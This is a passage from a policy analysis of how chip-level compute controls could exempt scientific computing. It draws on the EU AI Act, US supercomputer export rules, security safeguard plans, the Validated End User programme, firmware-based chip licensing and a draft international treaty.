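The Act's duties for general-purpose models begin when a company places the model on the market. Under Recital 97, building its own model into its own system and putting that system into service also counts as placing the model on the market. However, the same recital lifts the duties if the model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether a model that speeds up work on the next product is essential to that product.

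Development before release matters most for a chip-level rule, because the rule's intended targets are the companies that train the largest models. If the rule copied Article 2(8)'s exemption for such development, it would exempt nearly every training run it was meant to detect, since all initial training takes place before release.

### Evidence of purpose

Telemetry can't show purpose. If two groups train the same network on the same data and the same chips, one for a journal article and the other for a product, their power draw, memory use and data traffic will look the same. Attestation could confirm which program each group ran, but not why. The purpose can also change without any further computing, for example when someone licenses a research model for commercial use.

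The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by the information the provider supplies, including the technical documentation. The Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems make this stated purpose decisive, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Providers must assess the purpose before release, and regulators would assess a system split into several parts as a whole, to prevent circumvention. The draft addresses a different question from Article 2(6), but a chip-level rule could use the same method by requiring a written statement of purpose before a run and checking whether someone has divided one project into several.

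EU data protection law offers a more detailed test. The European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 1/2026 set out six factors for deciding whether the use of personal data counts as scientific research, as Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026) explains. A project that meets all six benefits from a presumption that it is scientific. One that misses a factor can still qualify, but whoever is responsible for the data must justify it. The guidelines do not apply to the AI Act or to chips, but each factor suggests documents that a computing group could produce:

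| Factor in the guidelines | Documents that could support it |
|---|---|
| Methodical approach | A research plan with a hypothesis or stated objective |
| Ethical standards | Approval from an ethics committee, where the field requires it |
| Verifiable and transparent results | A publication plan, or earlier peer-reviewed papers from the project |
| Independent researchers | Contract terms that let researchers choose their methods |
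| Benefit to general knowledge and wellbeing | A grant agreement that states the project's aims |
| Scientific contribution or novelty | Reviewers' reports on the application for computing time |

A company could assemble much of this for a commercial model, since product development is often methodical and novel. Documents that someone else also holds, such as a grant agreement, are harder to fabricate after a flag than an internal research plan. A reviewer should also ask for documents that might disprove the claim, such as a contract giving a sponsor exclusive rights to the results or an option to license them. The data protection guidelines allow commercial interests alongside scientific ones, so meeting their six factors would not prove a *sole* scientific purpose.

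These documents are usually less sensitive than the code and input files that a wrongly flagged group might otherwise have to disclose, but they cannot show that the job on the chips is the one they describe. They also take time to prepare. Bizzaro and Napolitano warn that the research provisions in data protection law have often created bureaucratic hurdles, especially for small institutions. A chip-level rule could limit this burden by accepting documents that a group has already prepared to apply for funding or computing time.

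### Wording an exemption for chips

Article 2(6) depends on how people use a finished system, so its wording does not fit a rule that acts during training. An exemption for a training run might read:

> A training run is exempt if scientific research is its only purpose, the operator declares this before the run begins, and the operator holds documents from that time to support the declaration. The operator must report any later use of the resulting model for another purpose.

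The word "only" would exclude the university group with a company partner, but replacing it with "main" would let a company present a product as research with a commercial side. A drafter could exempt partly commercial research below a certain amount of computing and require a purely scientific purpose above it. REACH similarly combines purpose with quantity through its one-tonne limit.

Hardware can measure the amount of computing far more easily than anyone can establish its purpose. The AI Act already uses this measure in Articles 51 and 52, under which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training computation exceeds a set amount, though the provider may contest this. A computing limit on the exemption for partly commercial research would also reduce the reward for a false declaration, because a run small enough to qualify would be too small to produce a frontier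 model.

Above the limit, a regulator would have to rely more on the operator's documents, and a company would gain the most from a false declaration. The regulator might reasonably require an independent review of the documents before such a run begins. For a national laboratory that regularly trains large scientific models, exempting the whole site might be simpler than proving the purpose of each run.

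## Licensing supercomputers by end use: US export rules

The United States controlled exports of scientific computers long before AI training became a concern, and it has used two methods. Under the older one, which partly survives, officials let a computer go abroad and supervised what people ran on it. For the largest machines, they now look at the computer's size, location and owner, and by default they refuse to license parts for one in China, whatever it computes. Unlike the EU's lawmakers, US officials wrote no exemption for science into the current rules, and their reasons are relevant to any exemption for scientific users of AI chips.

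### What section 744.23 controls

The Export Administration Regulations are the Commerce Department's rules for exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Most licence requirements depend on what the item is and where it is going. Section 744.23 adds requirements that depend on the item's end use, meaning what the buyer will do with it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) introduced the section in October 2022, in the same rule that restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

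The section's supercomputer paragraph requires a licence to send certain chips, computers and components to a supercomputer in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China. This description is based on the February 2025 wording in *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how BIS judges some applications under the section but did not change the supercomputer paragraph.

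The paragraph covers developing, producing, installing, operating, maintaining, repairing and refurbishing a supercomputer, as well as making components for one. Its listed categories include ordinary processors that usually need no licence for China, so a part that a Chinese office could buy without a licence may need one if it is going into a Chinese supercomputer. The list omits the category for the most advanced AI chips because those chips need a licence for China whatever machine they go into.

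The requirement applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the end use. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if an exporter consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

This test is hard to apply to a machine that is upgraded over time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) answered public comments in a revised rule a year later. One commenter had warned that a Chinese operator could start below the threshold and quietly upgrade past it with parts from other suppliers. The end-use statement the operator signed at the start would then be out of date, and exporters might need new statements from every Chinese computer installation, whatever its size.

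BIS confirmed that selling a supercomputer is not itself a covered activity, although a seller who knows of a violation can still break the law. It also agreed that the section does not cover items that are not used in those activities, such as the commenter's example of equipment for a supercomputer manufacturer's office network. The exporter still has to check whether the network plays any part in the covered work.

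BIS can also tell a company directly that a particular export needs a licence. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or direct such a notice, and BIS must confirm an oral notice in writing within two working days. A company that receives no notice must still comply with the section. A chip-level rule could borrow this procedure, since an operator ordered to slow a job needs to know who issued the order and to have it in writing.

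A licence exception lets an exporter ship goods without applying for a licence, but none is available for supercomputers under section 744.23. In 2022, BIS gave the example of a chip that an exporter could normally send to China as a replacement part, but not for a supercomputer. If a processor failed in a Chinese weather centre's supercomputer, its American supplier would have to apply for a licence to replace it.

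The supplier would probably not get a licence. BIS applies a presumption of denial if the destination is Macau or a D:5 country, or if the user has its headquarters or ultimate parent there. It applies a presumption of approval instead if the user has its headquarters in the United States or certain partner countries, unless a company from Macau or a D:5 country owns a majority of the user. BIS decides case by case for some less powerful AI chips, and when a foreign product that needs no licence would do the same job. A German carmaker's supercomputer in Shanghai would therefore start with a presumption of approval, while a Chinese university's climate computer there would start with a presumption of denial.

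Under the January 2026 amendment, BIS reviews exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from the United States to users in China case by case, if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The amendment does not cover the ordinary processors in the supercomputer paragraph. Read literally, the rules would let BIS approve the AI chips for a large Chinese machine on their merits while still presuming denial for the parts around them. The exporter must also certify that no end-use control prohibits the transaction, so it is unclear how large a machine BIS would accept.

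### How many chips make a supercomputer

BIS defines a supercomputer as a computing system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). One petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A note to the definition equates this space with 6,400 square feet of floor and racks 6.5 feet high. That floor would hold 400 racks standing side by side, each four feet by four feet.

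Nvidia rates its H100 at about 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second in 64-bit arithmetic, so the threshold corresponds to

10<sup>17</sup> ÷ (6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 1,500 chips.

With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, these chips would fill fewer than 50 racks. If the 1,000 chips in the university's climate run were H100s, they would provide 67 petaflops, which is below the threshold. But the definition applies to the whole machine rather than the job, so every chip the provider has connected in one place counts. The November 2026 rule on remote access starts at about half this size.

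The count varies with the type of arithmetic for which the maker designed the chip. Using makers' approximate peak rates, in trillions of operations a second:

| Chip | 64-bit peak | 32-bit peak | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300X | 163 | 163 | about 610 |
| Nvidia H100 | 67 | 67 | about 1,500 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.2 | 75 | about 2,700 |

Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit circuits from the B300, a newer chip for AI. Under the 64-bit test alone, a machine would need more than 80,000 B300s to count as a supercomputer, but the 32-bit test lowers that number to 2,700. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, 2,700 B300s are about four times as fast as 1,500 H100s, even though both machines are right at the threshold. A threshold in 64-bit operations is a suitable measure of capacity for weapons simulation, the use that most worried BIS, but it also measures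 capacity for climate modeling, and it would be a poor way to separate AI developers from scientists.

### Why civilian science has no exception

The supercomputer paragraph contains no exception for civilian science, although a note to the definition includes "scientific and engineering work" among the tasks of a supercomputer. The section also bars licence exceptions, so an exporter cannot use one from elsewhere in the regulations.

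BIS justified its 2022 rule by saying that China was using supercomputers to improve calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and that its government was spending heavily to remove barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. BIS cited the National University of Defense Technology, which had built the TianHe-1A and TianHe-2 supercomputers with American processors. Both were in national supercomputing centres, and US officials believed they were used for nuclear weapons work. The same rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations, including seven national supercomputing centres and four universities.

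The 2022 rule took effect before the public could comment on it, so BIS first answered comments in 2023. Some commenters stressed the benefits of trade with China. BIS replied that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" had made it much harder to identify exports that would have only civilian uses. It said it had chosen narrow controls to avoid "impairing trade for civil applications".

Another commenter asked for something close to a civilian exemption. Under the proposal, BIS would temporarily authorise exports for civil applications if US allies did not adopt similar controls and buyers could readily get equivalent products elsewhere. BIS did not adopt the proposal, but replied that it was keeping the rules under review and would make changes as warranted.

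BIS objects to a civilian exemption on the grounds that nobody can verify civilian use. The same machine can run a climate model one week and a weapons simulation the next, and its supplier cannot tell which. The objection is weaker against an exemption from a rule on AI training, because a reviewer often needs to establish only that a job is a simulation, not what it simulates, and the chips can supply some of the evidence. The objection still mostly holds for a laboratory that does train models, because telemetry cannot show why the laboratory trained them.

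Elsewhere in the regulations, BIS does distinguish public bodies by what they do. For encryption and cybersecurity exports, it classes weather services, standards bodies and most of public higher education as "less sensitive" government users, and science agencies and national laboratories as "more sensitive". A similar list could help a chip-level rule, since a regulator can easily check whether an organisation is a weather service. It would be least useful for national laboratories, which own many of the largest scientific machines and may do both civilian and military work.

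The number of licence applications is a poor measure of the harm to science. In 2022, BIS expected section 744.23 to add only five applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new controls on advanced chips. In 2026, after easing its policy on the H200, BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when officials judge each case than when they presume denial. Suppliers who expect a refusal may never apply, and the statistics then omit the research that their customers could not do. A regulator of AI chips could likewise underestimate the harm if it counted only the scientists who contested a restriction.

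### Allowing the computer and supervising its use

For less powerful machines, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) developed an alternative to refusing the export, called a security safeguard plan. The foreign user signs an undertaking about who may use the computer, what they may run on it and how US officials can check. *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, guidance that BIS revised after an amendment in April 2006, contains the standard terms, which applied to high-performance computers going to Computer Tier 3, a group of countries that included China, India and Pakistan.

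After US agencies had reviewed an application, BIS told the exporter which safeguards it required, and the exporter obtained the user's signature. According to other guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security, about 90% of licences for these countries carried the standard plan. Its main conditions were:

| Subject | What the operator undertook to do |
|---|---|
| Use | Run only activities that BIS had approved, and no work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to deliver them |
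| Access | Keep the machine in a secure building, approve every user and change passwords at unpredictable intervals |
| Monitoring | Monitor the computer's security around the clock |
| Programs | Inspect programs where necessary and remove any that broke the licence conditions |
| Logs | Record who used the machine, check the records against the licence and keep them for at least two years |
| Upgrades | Ask BIS before adding any computing power |
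| Remote users | Allow no remote computing without BIS's permission, and keep an audit trail of all users if BIS gave it |
| Inspection | Admit US officials at short notice and let them examine programs, logs and the list of users |

The operator's own security staff did the routine checking. If they found a program that broke the conditions, they had to remove it, and everyone else could keep using the machine. This remedy is much narrower than slowing or stopping chips, and it would suit a shared research computer on which one job out of hundreds looks suspicious.

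The plan also defined "computational access" as the ability to create, load or execute a program. This did not include retrieving stored data, or entering transactions into an approved program, as a bank clerk might. A forecaster could therefore download the results of a weather model without computational access, but a researcher who wanted to change the model's code needed it.

This distinction put a heavier burden on scientific users. BIS scrutinized universities, research institutions and military users more closely than most others, especially if people at other sites could run any program they liked. Each remote site might then have to sign its own addendum to the plan. A large corporation needed only one plan for all its remote staff if they could run only certain business applications. Scientists write and modify programs as part of their work, so rules that favor fixed software tend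 to be harder on them.

Some of the other conditions would be hard to repeat today. The operator had to approve every user, but the Harvard cluster mentioned earlier had more than 1,600 users, and a cloud provider may have many more. The operator also needed US permission before nationals of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria could use the machine, so a university would have had to ask before an Iranian doctoral student ran a job. For commercial users, permission was required only before such nationals could write their own programs. A chip-level rule would not need to restrict users by nationality, because it concerns the job rather than the user.

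The plan gave scientists little privacy. US inspectors could analyse any program on the machine, including unpublished research code, and the standard terms set no limit on how they could use what they learned. Inspection by the operator's staff would be less intrusive, but a dishonest operator could alter the logs before officials arrived. Attestation might reduce this conflict between privacy and reliable inspection. If the hardware signed a record of each program as it ran, inspectors could rely on the record and ask to see the code only when something did not match.

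The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)* to show exporters what a plan looked like. Its fictitious customer wants a server with 16 processors for "underwater weather forecasting", so BIS evidently considered weather forecasting a typical approved use. The sample is not evidence of how well the conditions worked or how much time a real forecasting centre spent complying with them. In the 1990s, the government estimated that compliance would take little time. *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), published by BIS under its earlier name, the Bureau of Export Administration, put the usage and authorisation logs at five minutes each and monthly reports at half an hour.

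### What survives of the safeguard plan

As of August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* still requires a signed plan with any application to export a high-performance computer to a Tier 3 country, or to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. Applications to export parts for upgrading a computer already in one of these countries also need a signed plan.

In 2006, BIS removed the supplement containing the detailed conditions from the regulations, and it now refers exporters to a sample on its website. This makes the conditions easier to adapt to a particular customer, but gives users less assurance about what officials may demand. A chip-level rule could avoid that problem by setting the limits of any inspection in the rule itself and leaving only technical details to guidance.

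BIS has also returned to supervised use for AI chips. Under the January 2026 policy, an exporter seeking case-by-case review must describe the customer's physical security and user-screening procedures. The exporter must also list any remote users who are based in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Iran and Russia. The facility must limit the computing it rents to others, including AI training and inference, so that unauthorised parties cannot get access. An independent US laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they leave the country.

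Most of these conditions, like those of the safeguard plan, concern who uses the machine. The older plan also required staff to inspect programs, while the new policy adds a technical check by a laboratory with no financial interest in the sale. This check establishes only what the chips can do, and it ends when they are shipped.

BIS has also been slow to deal with remote use of computers outside the controlled countries. In 2023, a commenter pointed out that Chinese users barred from having a supercomputer in China could rent one abroad. BIS shared the concern and said it was still considering how to respond. It issued its rule on remote access three years later.

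### How the thresholds aged

A fixed threshold in operations per second becomes stricter over time because ordinary machines get faster. US officials have had to deal with this repeatedly. In February 1994, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) revised the definition of a supercomputer. Less than two years later, the bureau removed the term from the regulations.

The 1996 rule replaced it with performance levels for four groups of countries. The unit was MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available on world markets within two years, and considered that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more had a significant number of strategic uses. For Tier 3 countries, this gave three bands:

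- Up to 2,000 MTOPS, exporters needed no individual licence.
- Between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, they needed none for civilian users, but did need one for military users and for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles.
- Above 7,000 MTOPS, every customer needed an individual licence.

The middle band was in effect an exemption for civilian use, with an upper limit on performance. The bureau's example was a 5,000-MTOPS graphics workstation for a civilian customer in India. Exporters had to record the end user's name and address, the end use and the machine's performance, but did not have to wait for approval. The banded system is a useful precedent for AI chips because it required evidence of purpose only where purpose made a difference. The smallest machines posed too little risk to justify asking about end use, and the bureau would not rely on the exporter's judgement for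 the largest.

Faster computers soon made the levels that had seemed high in 1996 look low. In 2003, the United States raised the control level for computers from 28,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, almost sevenfold in one step. An H100 chip performs about 7,000 times as many operations per second as a 10,000-MTOPS machine, though the units are not quite comparable.

Raising the threshold did not solve every problem, because the unit used to measure performance was outdated. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), officials considered counting a computer's processors or using more rigorous formulas that included the speed of its memory or of the links between processors. They rejected these alternatives because they were hard to define or would have required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

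Officials instead chose "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations a second). The formula counts only 64-bit arithmetic, which they considered the most meaningful measure. It gives more weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, because computers built from them had more value for national security.

The thresholds set in the new unit have also needed frequent adjustment. Under guidance from the following years, exporters had to file a report after shipping any licensed machine above 0.75 weighted teraflops to a Tier 3 country. The fictitious server in Atlantis, at 0.80, was just above that threshold. By 2023, according to a commenter to BIS, the control level for computers was 29 weighted teraflops and about to rise to 70. BIS also used a separate measure for AI chips by then, which rates each chip individually,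 whereas adjusted peak performance adds up all the processors in a computer.

US officials restored a supercomputer category to the regulations in 2022, with a threshold of 100 petaflops that still applied in August 2026. Chips have become faster since 2022, so smaller clusters now exceed the threshold. In the 1990s, officials planned to review their thresholds every 18 to 24 months. A chip-level rule would need a similar schedule, and regulators would have to publish the result of each review even if the threshold stayed the same. Without regular reviews, a threshold that excludes university computers when the rule begins could cover many of them a few years later.

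Reviewers also need to check whether the unit of measurement still suits its purpose. In 2006, officials chose 64-bit arithmetic, which was reasonable for weapons simulation, but raising the threshold would not make it a good measure of AI training. The formulas they rejected might suit AI better, since training depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, but manufacturers could still object to disclosing the data required.

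### Deciding before delivery and after

Under section 744.23, the exporter must wait until BIS approves the export. The buyer does not have the computer yet, so the delay, though harmful, does not interrupt any calculation, and the applicant can plan around it. Pausing a job that is already running until it is approved would do much more harm, so a chip-level rule should let a flagged job continue during review unless there is strong evidence against it.

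A mistaken approval is also harder to correct under export licensing than it would be if a regulator could slow chips remotely. Once a supercomputer has reached another country, US officials can do little about it beyond refusing spare parts and future licences, which is a reasonable argument for presuming denial in doubtful cases. With remote control, letting a suspicious job run for another day would give away only a day of computing, unless the job was about to finish. The regulator could therefore give scientists the benefit of the doubt more often than BIS does.

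The legal test of "knowledge" could also serve as a standard of evidence for flagged jobs. It requires awareness of a high probability, and a flag alone often falls short of that. In the base case for a computing centre, for instance, only one flag in four was correct. The test also covers deliberate ignorance, so an operator could not escape responsibility by ignoring repeated flags or refusing to ask a customer what a job was.

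Consent is harder to reproduce under FlexHEG. A foreign laboratory that signed a safeguard plan knew the conditions and could buy a different computer instead. A laboratory using FlexHEG chips would have no such choice about rules added by a software update after the purchase. A sale contract could restore some of that choice by stating which restrictions the seller or a regulator may add after the sale, and which scientific uses will remain exempt for as long as the buyer keeps the chips.

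## Registering exempt facilities

Under a registered-facility exemption, the regulator mostly checks the site rather than each job, so it must confirm that the centre does scientific work and can account for its chips. Nobody has set up such a register for AI chips. The closest precedent is the US Validated End User (VEU) programme, under which BIS approves foreign buyers in advance. BIS extended it to data centres in 2024 and ended that extension in November 2026.

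### The Validated End User programme

Once BIS has validated a buyer, suppliers can ship it an agreed list of controlled goods without applying for a licence each time. Under the rules in BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* as of November 2024, general VEU status was open to organisations in China and India. Data Center VEU status, which BIS had added that October, was open to sites in any country where advanced AI chips needed a licence, except countries under US arms embargoes.

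A committee of officials judged applicants on whether they had a record of "exclusive engagement in appropriate end-use activities", could prevent misuse of their computing, and would admit US inspectors. It also weighed the host country's export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it might seek assurances from the host government, and that the regulations would list each approved site by name and location.

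The programme spared approved data centres the wait for a licence but required them to report to the US government every six months. Each report covered the chips the centre held, when they had arrived, how the centre was using its computing power, and what each current customer was doing. US officials could also review the records on site.

In January 2025, BIS split Data Center VEU status into two types (Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025)). One let companies from the US and certain partner countries build in most of the world under a single approval. The other approved specified locations up to a specified size. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule containing this split (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025)). The rule on remote access that took effect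 on 19 November 2026 removed Data Center VEU status (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). Because the programme operated so briefly, it is more useful as a list of questions to ask a data centre than as evidence that the answers can be trusted.

BIS still attaches reporting requirements to exemptions. Under the new rule, buyers headquartered in the US need no licence for chips in five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but must report monthly (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

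### Eligibility and application

A regulator could admit organisations by type, such as weather services and public universities, or by how well they control their machines. Type is easy to check, but a rule based on it would admit a careless university and exclude a careful company that only runs simulations. Checking controls takes longer and favours large centres with compliance staff. A reasonable compromise is to accept any organisation whose main work is non-AI computing, with stricter requirements for larger machines. Copying the word "exclusive" from the VEU criteria would be a poor choice, since most large science centres now do some AI training.

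BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* required applicants for Data Center VEU status to describe their ownership, their links to governments and armed forces, their current and potential customers, and their plans for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. Applicants also had to explain how they would keep Chinese equipment out of their supply chains, which is irrelevant to whether a scientific workload, such as a climate model, resembles AI training.

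Applicants had to describe how much computing each end use required, which would be very useful information for chips too. If a centre states that simulation will take 90% of its chip-hours and small training runs the rest, a regulator can compare that with later usage. A customer list is less practical for a research centre, where students come and go every term. A list of approved projects would serve the same purpose with less upkeep.

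The applicant also needs to know what registration will remove. Using the earlier base case of 20,000 jobs a month, the options are:

| Registration removes | Work left for the centre | What the regulator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic throttling only | Answering about 600 wrong flags a month | A fast response |
| Throttling and reporting of flags | Reading the flags itself and keeping records | Seeing a flag unless the centre passes it on |
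| Measurement as well | Keeping its ordinary job records | Any sensor evidence of what the chips ran |

A centre exempted only from automatic throttling still needs nearly four full-time staff to handle explanations. Exempting most public centres from reporting flags seems better, because their own staff can dismiss obvious mistakes without sending research code to a regulator. This exemption relies on the centre's honesty, so the regulator needs a way to inspect the records. Removing measurement as well saves little more work and makes any later inspection much weaker.

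A refusal should leave the applicant no worse off than before. Under the VEU rules, a refusal created no new licence requirement and did not count against later licence applications. A centre refused registration for its site could likewise still seek protection for individual jobs.

### How a chip learns that it is exempt

The register has to identify chips as well as addresses, because centres replace, sell and lend their hardware. A list of serial numbers is easy to compile, usually with software. The regulator must then decide how often to ask for an update. BIS chose every six months, so a chip could be missing for months before an update reveals it.

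If a person or a server outside the chip receives the flags, the chip does not need to store its exemption status. The recipient looks up the chip's serial number in the register and ignores the flag if the chip is exempt. The chip needs its own proof of exemption only if it enforces the rule itself.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes how a chip could receive such proof. His proposal is a minimal version of offline licensing that a manufacturer could deliver by updating firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. A regulator issues each chip with a small signed file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's operations. The chip then follows these steps:

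1. When it starts, or when its allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the identity number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used, and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
3. It records the licence as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It counts the meter down as it runs. At zero it halts and looks for another licence.

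Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. An H100 running at about 1.8 billion cycles a second would use that up in

10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 560,000 seconds, or about six and a half days.

The licence has no field for a calendar date or location. An expiry date would need a clock that the chip's owner could not set back, whereas any AI chip can count its own cycles.

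Petrie's design requires a licence for any computing, so a weather centre would need one as much as an AI company would. The design has no classifier that could wrongly flag scientific work. The risk to scientists is that a licence renewal fails to arrive, so a registered centre would mainly want automatic renewals and spare licences in reserve.

A regulator could adapt the same file for a chip that does throttle suspected training. The file would carry the registered site's code and an additional instruction not to slow the chip in response to a flag. The secure processor in a FlexHEG design could read the file. Petrie does not describe this adaptation.

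Petrie concludes from public documents that the H100 probably has the security features his design requires, though it is unclear how much protected memory is free. He acknowledges that physical attacks could defeat the design, but expects them to be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could also issue licences, so Petrie suggests requiring several regulators to sign.

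*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a later design that would be harder to bypass. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, and each block would check for a valid licence before allowing essential operations. This requires new chips, so it could not protect or restrict the machines that science centres already own.

### When a chip moves or its licence lapses

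Moving a chip normally means switching it off. In the firmware design, a chip that loses power also loses the unused part of its current licence. It would start at the new site only if it had another unused licence in its memory. A smuggler therefore needs a stock of licences, and a regulator who notices missing chips can refuse to issue more.

A computing centre restarts its nodes for repairs and updates, and each restart could waste up to a week's allowance. Spare licences prevent an interruption, but they also let a stolen chip run for longer. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue new licences only after chips attest that they have used their old ones, which would limit the number of spares but still allow some.

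Memory also limits how short a licence can be. The safest place to record used licences may have only tens or hundreds of free bits. If each licence used one bit and a chip had 100 free, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover a five-year life. A chip moved with one unused licence could then run for about 18 days.

A location check could reveal sooner that a chip had left the country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one method, in which trusted servers send the chip a cryptographic challenge and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. The check could not distinguish the weather centre from a company across town, so the inventory and occasional visits would still have to establish which building a chip is in.

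The proposals differ on what should happen when a chip is in an unauthorised area or lacks a valid licence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that a chip in an unauthorised area could shut down or lose some functions. Petrie's firmware chip does no computation without a licence. O'Gara and colleagues allow for a milder result, in which a chip with an expired licence runs at reduced capacity.

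A lapsed science exemption should return the chip to the ordinary rules rather than halt it. Under those rules, the chip runs at full speed unless a flag leads to some action. A climate group that renewed late would then lose its protection from wrong flags, but not its three-week run. If a centre moved some nodes to a new building, it could keep using them while the regulator updated the register. Halting makes sense for stolen chips, where the aim is to make them worthless, and the regulator can keep that power separate from the exemption.

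### Obligations for the centre's users

A centre can promise that its machines will be used only for science, but its users choose which programs to run. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich has faced a similar problem under export-control law. Its *Compliance with German Export Control Regulations* divides the duties among three groups. Project leaders sign a declaration. End users accept their own version with a click when they manage their accounts. "Master Users", who request accounts for projects at their institutions, must confirm that they will request accounts only after the project leader has signed.

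The project leader takes on the most obligations. In LRZ's *Declaration of Compliance with German Export Control Regulations* (2022), the leader promises not to use the computers for research on subjects such as weapons, missiles or building nuclear facilities. The leader must also tell LRZ and the Master User about any relevant change in the research topic. The form also states that the constitutional freedom of generally accessible basic research is unaffected.

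LRZ's *Declaration of Compliance with German Export Control Regulations* for Master Users does not require them to assess a project's content unless they lead the project themselves. They only have to collect the form, file it, and report any account whose project leader refuses to sign. LRZ says it saw no other practicable way to introduce the system across a university.

*Export control and HPC* (2024), a presentation from the German university FAU Erlangen-Nuremberg, likewise tells applicants for computing time that they are responsible for the whole project for as long as it lasts.

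An exempt facility could add one page to such a form. The project leader would state whether the project trains AI models, estimate the largest run in chip-hours, and promise to report any change before it happens. The duty to report changes matters most, because a group that begins with a conventional climate model may later train a network to replace part of it. Signing the page would remind honest users that a new training run may fall outside the exemption. It would not stop a dishonest user, but it would give the centre clear grounds to close the account.

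Each project has only a modest amount of work to do, though someone at each university has to chase signatures. LRZ also required forms for projects that were already running. A new register would have the same backlog in its first year, so existing projects should keep their access while their leaders respond.

### Renewal and withdrawal

The site's registration and the chips' licences can run for different periods. A regulator might review the site only every two years to keep the paperwork tolerable, but have the licences renew automatically every few weeks so that they can be withdrawn quickly.

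BIS relied on continuous reporting instead of a fixed term. It treated everything in a VEU application as a continuing statement of fact, and applicants had to report any material change promptly. It could revise, suspend or revoke the status in whole or in part, and section 748.15 set no notice period. A science centre awards computing time months ahead, so it needs more certainty. The regulator should give notice before withdrawing status for late paperwork, and should suspend it immediately only on strong evidence of covered training or missing chips.

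Partial withdrawal is especially valuable because, if one project breaks the conditions, the regulator can suspend the exemption for that project's chips without disrupting the forecasts. Licences tied to individual chips make this technically simple.

Petrie notes that regulators could delay licences more broadly if an AI system showed very dangerous capabilities. Such a pause would halt simulations along with AI training unless the regulator had committed to keep issuing licences to registered science sites. A centre should ask for that commitment before it accepts chips that cannot run without a licence.

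### Monitoring every large site: a draft treaty

The most restrictive detailed proposal gives science sites no such exemption. It is a treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for a coalition led by the United States and China. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, and they acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

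The draft would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any connected group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Three eight-chip servers in one building would exceed that limit. The draft's examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer". The US export threshold for a supercomputer is about 1,500 H100s, more than 90 times the draft's limit.

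Scher and colleagues found no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they would monitor any large cluster that someone could configure for AI, whatever its owner uses it for. The draft explicitly permits climate modelling and drug discovery as research, but the computers that run them would still be subject to inspection.

Countries would register these clusters within 120 days and update the register every 90 days. They would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any AI chip, even within the country. Emergency moves for safety or security could go ahead immediately, but a centre borrowing a replacement chip to finish a simulation might have to wait. Broken chips would stay on the register until officials certified their destruction.

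Under the draft, inspectors could adjust their methods to how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A weather centre might therefore get sensors and occasional visits, while a former AI training site might get permanent inspectors. Scher and colleagues had military and intelligence computers in mind as sensitive sites, and they warn that unequal treatment could seem unfair.

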